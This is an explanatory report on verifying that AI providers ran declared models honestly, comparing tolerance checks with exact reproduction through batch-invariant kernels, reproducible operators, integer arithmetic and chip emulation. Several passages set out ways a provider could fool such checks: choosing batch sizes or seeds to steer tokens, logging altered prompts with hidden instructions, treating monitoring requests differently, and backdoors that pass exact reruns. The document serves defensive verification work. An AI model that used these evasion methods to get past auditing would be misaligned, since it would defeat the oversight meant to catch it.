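A provider loses much of that excuse if it must declare its configuration in advance. The declaration would cover the chip, software versions, number format, sampling settings and any added instructions, and a log would record details that change between requests, such as the batch size and server. The verifier can then set a tolerance for that specific configuration and test any explanation the provider offers.

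| Provider's explanation | How the verifier can test it |
|---|---|
| Random rounding noise | Measure many different inputs. The average difference should approach the honest average. |
| Different chip or software | Rerun the request on the logged chip and software. The difference should disappear or fall within the tighter tolerance. |
| Different sampling setting or added instruction | Rerun with the logged setting. The result should match. |
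| Request sent to the wrong server | Compare the server's log with other requests it handled at the time. They should show the same problem. |
| Software fault | Rerun the faulty version and the repaired one. The difference should appear only in the first. |

A provider should commit to its log, for instance by publishing a hash, before the verifier selects requests. Otherwise, after learning which request failed, it could search for a configuration that produces the suspicious answer and log that one. The verifier also needs access to similar hardware, either directly or through a trusted third party. Even with these measures, a faithful rerun can't expose a backdoor in the declared model.

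A failed rerun does not prove guilt either, since Anthropic could not always reproduce its own fault. Evidence about intent has to come from the pattern of differences. An accidental fault should usually affect test prompts and ordinary prompts alike. Chauvin and colleagues point out that a provider could recognize monitoring requests and answer only those consistently. Such selective behavior would be hard to explain as an accident. It also matters whether the differences save the provider money or favor a particular outcome, and whether they stop once someone reports them.

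Commercial customers can often act without deciding whether a failure was deliberate. Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to stop using any reseller that fails one stage of their audit. Under the scheme by Yao and colleagues, whoever loses a dispute forfeits a deposit, whatever the reason. These simple rules give providers a reason to prevent faults as well as fraud.

States verifying an AI agreement would have more to lose from a mistaken accusation and could not switch suppliers, so a graded response would suit them better. After a first anomaly, they would rerun the computation and request the relevant logs. If the anomaly remained unexplained, they would check the same servers more often. Inspectors would visit or examine the hardware only if the problem persisted. The agreement would need to set a deadline for each step, because a state could otherwise keep cheating while it offered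 new explanations.

The parties could also agree in advance on how many unexplained anomalies are too many. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, 10,000 honest checks should produce about 10 alarms. The chance of 25 or more is only about 1 in 20,000, so noise could not credibly explain all of them, even if it could explain any one of them. This calculation assumes that the alarms are independent. One fault could cause many alarms, so the verifier would first have to group those that came from the same server or software version.

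## When an exact match is necessary, and what it costs

Counting unexplained anomalies makes sense only if honest runs produce some. If both sides can reproduce every bit, a verifier should see none, and a single mismatch means something was wrong with the prover's declaration, log or equipment. Exact reproduction may add almost no overhead for the prover or make training several times slower, depending on how much the two sides' hardware and software differ.

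### Conditions that favor an exact match

A check that compares hashes can't allow a tolerance. Rounding the numbers before hashing them doesn't reliably fix this, because two honest values that differ slightly will still round differently if a rounding boundary lies between them. If the rounding step is 1,000 times the noise between honest values, this happens to about one value in 1,000, so the chance that all 4,096 activations at one token position round the same way is only 1.7%. A step a million times the noise raises the chance to 99.6%, but even in 32-bit arithmetic, with noise of about a millionth, that step would be roughly as large as the activations. A lot of tampering would then leave the hash unchanged. Srivastava and colleagues solve the same problem for training by logging rounding choices.

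Cryptographic proofs are equally strict. They let a verifier confirm the result of a calculation without repeating it, but each proof covers one precisely defined calculation. A prover could show that two numbers are close, but only if the calculation includes that comparison as an explicit step.

Disputes are easier to settle when there is only one right answer. In *Verde*, a client gives the same job to several providers, and a referee with little computing power decides between those who disagree. The referee first searches for the training step at which their saved states diverged. The providers then hash the inputs and outputs of every operation in that step, and the referee recomputes only the first operation on which they differ. If the providers save 20 states in each round of the search, they repeat less than 6% of the training. The client gets the right result as long as at least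 one provider is honest.

Without exact arithmetic, two honest providers with different chips could get different results at the first operation, and the search would end there. Yao and colleagues settle disputes with tolerances instead, but this lets a prover win by spreading a change over thousands of operations, which an exact match would prevent.

A verifier of training can restart from a saved state every few steps, so compounding error is a weaker reason to require an exact match than it seems. But low-precision formats increase the noise within each step. According to *CertiSum*, splitting a model across four GPUs instead of two changed 18 times as many of its next-token predictions in a 4-bit format as in bfloat16. When the same 8-billion-parameter model was trained on AMD and NVIDIA chips with each vendor's own 4-bit routines, its prediction errors differed between the chips from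 the first step onward. The gap was typically about 1% but reached 13% on web text and 20% on code. If developers keep moving to smaller formats, tolerances will have to grow to accept honest runs.

If the verifier sets its tolerance by measuring noise, a prover who can influence the noise can loosen the tolerance. Requiring an exact match prevents this, but the prover may still be able to choose among legitimate configurations. For example, if the verifier accepts whatever batch size the prover logs for each token, the prover can exploit near ties. When two tokens are nearly tied, it can try several batch sizes and log one that produces the token it prefers, and the recomputation will match exactly. The verifier can prevent this by fixing the batch size in advance or by requiring arithmetic that gives the same result at every batch size. Cankaya also mentions recording the whole batch, but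 this helps less because the prover could still choose which requests to group together.

An exact match is most valuable when a few chosen tokens could do serious damage. Under the check that Rinberg and colleagues tested, a tamperer can choose between tokens at about 2% of positions, so hundreds of millions of versions of a 1,000-token answer could pass. If every logit must match exactly and the inputs, seed, configuration and tie-breaking rule are fixed, only one version can pass.

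A tolerance is enough for many other purposes. Karvonen and colleagues could identify 4-bit weights from a few hundred tokens, or from two if they compared activations, so a customer who suspects the provider of serving a cheaper model gains little from an exact match. A tolerance also suits a verifier who can't find out which chip or software the prover used. And if 32-bit arithmetic lets the verifier require every logit to match within 0.001, a tamperer with a fixed seed has on average about three versions of a 1,000-token answer to choose from, which would be acceptable in most commercial settings.

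### Fixing the order of addition

The way to get an exact match with the least overhead is to leave the software alone and record more about each run. Cankaya repeated inference exactly on the same model of chip without special settings. Besides the fixed details of the setup, the prover logs only the batch size at each step. If the server processes new prompts and unfinished answers in the same pass, the prover must also log their lengths.

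Batch-invariant kernels add the terms of each sum in the same order however many requests are processed together, so the batch size doesn't affect the result. The fixed order also prevents them from splitting a sum among idle cores when the batch is small. Thinking Machines Lab published such kernels in 2025, and vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving language models, now offer modes based on the same idea.

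Estimates of the slowdown vary widely. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, cite a loss of about 20% in matrix-multiplication speed for the original kernels. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, measured a 63% loss for the matrices in one layer of an 8-billion-parameter model. When they served 11 requests at once with SGLang, deterministic mode reduced the server's output from 931 tokens per second to 415, even though only one of the requests needed it.

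The Chinese developer DeepSeek reports much better results. According to Yang and colleagues, it wrote its own batch-invariant matrix library for its V4 models, and the library matches or beats the usual method in most major cases. The slowdown therefore seems to depend largely on how much engineering has gone into the kernels.

Gond and colleagues propose a way to avoid rewriting most of the kernels. The server generates tokens at full speed, then replays them in windows of fixed size, which keeps the order of addition the same. If a replayed token differs from the original, the server discards everything after the last match and continues from there. More than half of requests needed no correction, and requests that don't need exact repetition can skip the replay. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads each batch to a repeatable shape, so most of the fast kernels can stay unchanged.

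These modes do not always produce identical results. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) compared complete sets of logits from vLLM and SGLang while varying how the server ran the computation. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four deterministic configurations passed every test. On Gemma 3 4B, all four failed some comparisons in every category. The table shows how many comparisons matched for Gemma. FlashAttention 3 and Triton are alternative versions of the attention kernel, and the last row is the team's own software.

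| Deterministic mode | Different batches | Prompt read in pieces | Answer generated or read back | Earlier work reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, FlashAttention 3 | 193 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 11 of 14 |
| vLLM, Triton | 242 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 192 of 384 | 13 of 14 |
| SGLang, FlashAttention 3 | 206 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 10 of 14 |
| SGLang, Triton | 256 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 3 of 384 | 9 of 14 |
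| Vosti | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |

Some of the mismatches arose because the FlashAttention kernel's method depended on the length of the longest text in the batch, so one user's long prompt could change the rounding in another user's answer.

The fourth column matters most to a verifier, who normally processes the whole answer in one pass. If that pass produces different bits from token-by-token generation, the verifier also has to generate the answer token by token and loses most of the speed advantage. SGLang's Triton version passed every batch test but matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons, even on Llama.

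Vosti chooses its kernels before it starts and never changes them in response to load. Its creators also wrote a machine-checked proof that neither scheduling nor the reuse of earlier work can change the logits, assuming the compiler and chip behave as expected. Vosti matched on all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It generated tokens 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's deterministic modes, but was slower than SGLang's deterministic modes and both programs' ordinary modes. It runs on a single GPU, and the guarantee does not extend to other types of chip.

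Fixing the order doesn't have to make a model less accurate. *ReplayAudit* reports repeating 2,100 fine-tuning steps exactly on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. On the two smaller models, accuracy stayed within about 0.01 percentage points of that from ordinary bfloat16 training.

### Operators that agree across chips

Verde comes with RepOps, a library of operations that give identical bits on different chips. In a matrix multiplication, the library computes the separate outputs in parallel but adds the terms of each output one after another. This leaves some of the GPU's capacity unused, especially when the matrices are small. The table shows how much longer the 2025 version took than ordinary software, with both using 32-bit arithmetic. DistilBERT is a small language model with 66 million parameters.

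| Model | GPU | Inference | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | T4 | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT | A100 | 84% | 312% |
| Llama 1B | T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama 1B | A100 | 58% | 67% |
| Llama 8B | A100 | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

That version worked only on one GPU at a time. The current one, which Gensyn used to train the model in *OPEN-1B*, works across a cluster and supports NVIDIA and Apple GPUs as well as ordinary processors. Getting identical results on all of them required several rules besides a fixed order of addition. Some chips calculate a × b + c in one step and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition, so RepOps always rounds twice. Apple's GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, so RepOps does the same on every other chip. It also calculates each random number directly from the seed and the number's position,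 so dividing the work differently can't change it.

Training was 6.8 times slower than with optimized bfloat16 software on one eight-GPU machine, and 5.2 times slower on six such machines. These slowdowns are much larger than the 67% in the table, partly because the ordinary software could use the GPU's fast low-precision matrix units, which the 32-bit tests largely left out. Hashing the model added about six seconds to every step. Altogether, training on 400 billion tokens took 27.8 days. It would have taken about four days at the speed Gensyn measured for ordinary software on the same machines.

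Gensyn used 8-bit integers for much of the arithmetic because reproducible bfloat16 would have been even slower. Because of the cost and its limited resources, Gensyn trained OPEN-1B on about a tenth as much text as a comparable open model, and it scored lower on benchmarks. Anyone can replay a training step on their own hardware, although *CertiSum* points out that Gensyn has not reported replaying one on a different number of devices.

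*CertiSum* avoids most of this slowdown by making the order of addition irrelevant. In the 4-bit format it uses, every number is a small whole number multiplied by a shared power of two. A 32-bit total can hold any whole number up to 2^24, or about 16.8 million, without rounding. If the absolute values of the terms in a sum add up to less than that, no partial total can exceed it, so every order gives the same answer. The software estimates this limit from simple statistics on each row of the matrices and recalculates any result it can't confirm, this time exactly. In one training run, 24 binary digits were enough for 99.2% of the results.

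The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on AMD and NVIDIA chips, with one GPU and with four, and the final weights were bit-for-bit identical. They also changed the number of AMD GPUs and how the work was split among them several times during a run, and the result stayed the same. On larger inputs, the method took 12–61% longer than the same 4-bit training without exact sums. Training on code took 16–22% longer than training on web text, mainly because of extra checks and exact recalculation. The tests covered models with 8 to 14 billion parameters and used up to four GPUs, far fewer than the largest training runs use.

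### Whole-number arithmetic

Adding whole numbers gives the same total in any order, as long as the result fits in the available space. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic, and Verifiable Distributed Inference* (Karim, 2026) describes software that runs existing language models entirely in whole-number arithmetic. The software does a one-time conversion of each weight to one of about 531,000 levels, and it adds the products using 64 bits, which is enough to prevent overflow. Precomputed tables replace functions such as exponentials. The software also specifies how to round and what happens when a number is too large, because avoiding floating-point numbers does not by itself guarantee an exact match.

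Karim ran a half-billion-parameter model on an Apple processor and an AMD processor, and the hashes of the logits were identical. The software also split a 106-billion-parameter model across three computers and produced the same hash as on a single computer. The evidence for GPUs is weaker because the test covered only one matrix multiplication. Karim doesn't claim that the software is faster. Even after optimization, the small model took 11.4 seconds for one pass over 512 tokens.

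The integer version is also a slightly different model. In a test of 512 positions, its top token differed from the floating-point version's at three. A provider therefore has to declare and serve the integer version, or the verifier would find mismatches in honest answers. Karim leaves a guarantee against a dishonest server to future work.

Many cryptographic proofs use whole numbers for a related reason, because their mathematics typically uses whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, and reproducing floating-point rounding in that system takes many extra steps. In early 2025, *Verde* put the prover's work at at least 10,000 times that of the original computation. A 2024 system took over a minute to prove one pass of a model with 125 million parameters, and about 15 minutes to prove one training step. Cankaya notes that proofs for language models have since become considerably faster,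 but they still require a deterministic computation.

### Emulating the prover's chip

A verifier can also emulate the prover's chip without changing the prover's software. Emulation produces the same bits as the original hardware if it copies every rounding decision, including those the manufacturer doesn't document.

Badash and colleagues worked out the order in which NVIDIA's matrix units add numbers by placing very large values that cancel out in some positions of a sum and tiny values in the others. If the chip adds the large values to one another first, they cancel and the tiny values remain in the result. If it adds a tiny value to a large one before then, rounding erases the tiny value. Trying every combination of positions shows which numbers the chip groups together. In 16-bit arithmetic, an A100 adds eight products to the running total and then the next eight, while an H100 adds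 all 16 at once and keeps an extra binary digit.

The resulting simulator matched the chips on 100,000 random multiplications of small matrices, but Badash and colleagues had not yet built it into a complete model. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) extends this kind of simulation to nine NVIDIA chips, from the A2 to the newer B200. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) covers three generations of AMD hardware, each of which adds numbers differently.

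Cankaya used earlier hardware models, including one called MMA-Sim, to emulate a whole language model on an ordinary processor. This also required copying the GPU's approximate exponentials and square roots. For the exponential, Cankaya recorded the GPU's output for every possible 32-bit input in a four-gigabyte table. In an emulated attention block processing 4,000 tokens, all 71 million intermediate values matched the GPU's. The emulated feed-forward block also matched on four types of NVIDIA chip, and Cankaya tested a pass through all 36 layers of a 4-billion-parameter model.

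The main obstacle was cuBLAS, NVIDIA's closed-source matrix library. It picks a kernel for each matrix shape by unpublished rules, so Cankaya cataloged its choices. On H100s, the library sometimes picks a kernel that the emulator doesn't cover, mostly for texts under 250 tokens. Yang and colleagues have since worked out the library's order of addition without its source code and written kernels that match its results bit for bit on the H100 and two newer chips. Their kernels run on GPUs, but an emulator could follow the same order.

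Emulation is slow, but checking only a random sample of requests keeps the total computation manageable. Cankaya considers a verifier who rechecks 3,200 requests a day, each with 6,000 tokens, on a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. The arithmetic alone would occupy about three server processors, and emulation probably multiplies this by at least ten. On the same assumptions, checking 32,000 requests of 100,000 tokens each would take about 4,600 processors.

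The emulator doesn't yet cover training or mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their weights and include most of the largest models. Cankaya expects the method to extend to them because they use the same basic operations, several of which gave exactly the same results when repeated in ordinary tests on GPUs.

### What an exact match leaves open

An exact match shows that the declared computation produces the recorded result, but not that the declared model is free of backdoors. Checking the training exactly, as *OPEN-1B* allows, can rule out undeclared data. But harmful examples in the declared data will pass this check, so someone still has to examine the data.

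An exact match also doesn't show that the software works as intended. Qin and colleagues point out that a program that always returned zeros would be deterministic. Yang and colleagues found a bug in cuBLAS, which they excluded from their count of matching results. A verifier who emulates a chip and its software has to copy such bugs too, or honest runs will fail the check.

The inputs and the seed need separate protection. A prover who adds a hidden instruction to a customer's prompt and logs the altered version will pass the check. The customer can prevent this by keeping a signed copy of the original prompt. The verifier or the customer also has to choose the seed, so that the prover can't try different seeds until one produces the output they want.

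Unreported computation is harder to detect. A prover might add secret requests to a batch and log only the rest. With ordinary kernels, the larger batch often changes the rounding in the reported answers, so checking for an exact match can expose the secret requests. But Cankaya found that neighboring batch sizes sometimes give identical bits, and that batch size made no difference in the pass that reads the prompt once the text exceeded about 4,000 tokens. Batch-invariant kernels remove this clue. A verifier worried about hidden work may therefore prefer kernels whose results depend on batch size, although they give the prover more configurations to choose from.

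No check on recorded answers can detect work done on a separate machine or left out of the log. To detect such work, the verifier needs other evidence, such as network monitoring or an inventory of the chips.

Exact matching also makes honest mistakes easier to notice. An unrecorded software update could make thousands of answers fail at once, even if none changed in a way a user would see. The verifier can recompute a failed answer with other software versions, chips and batch sizes. If one of these setups reproduces every bit, the prover very likely used it. That could explain the mismatch, but it would not show whether the false log entry was deliberate.
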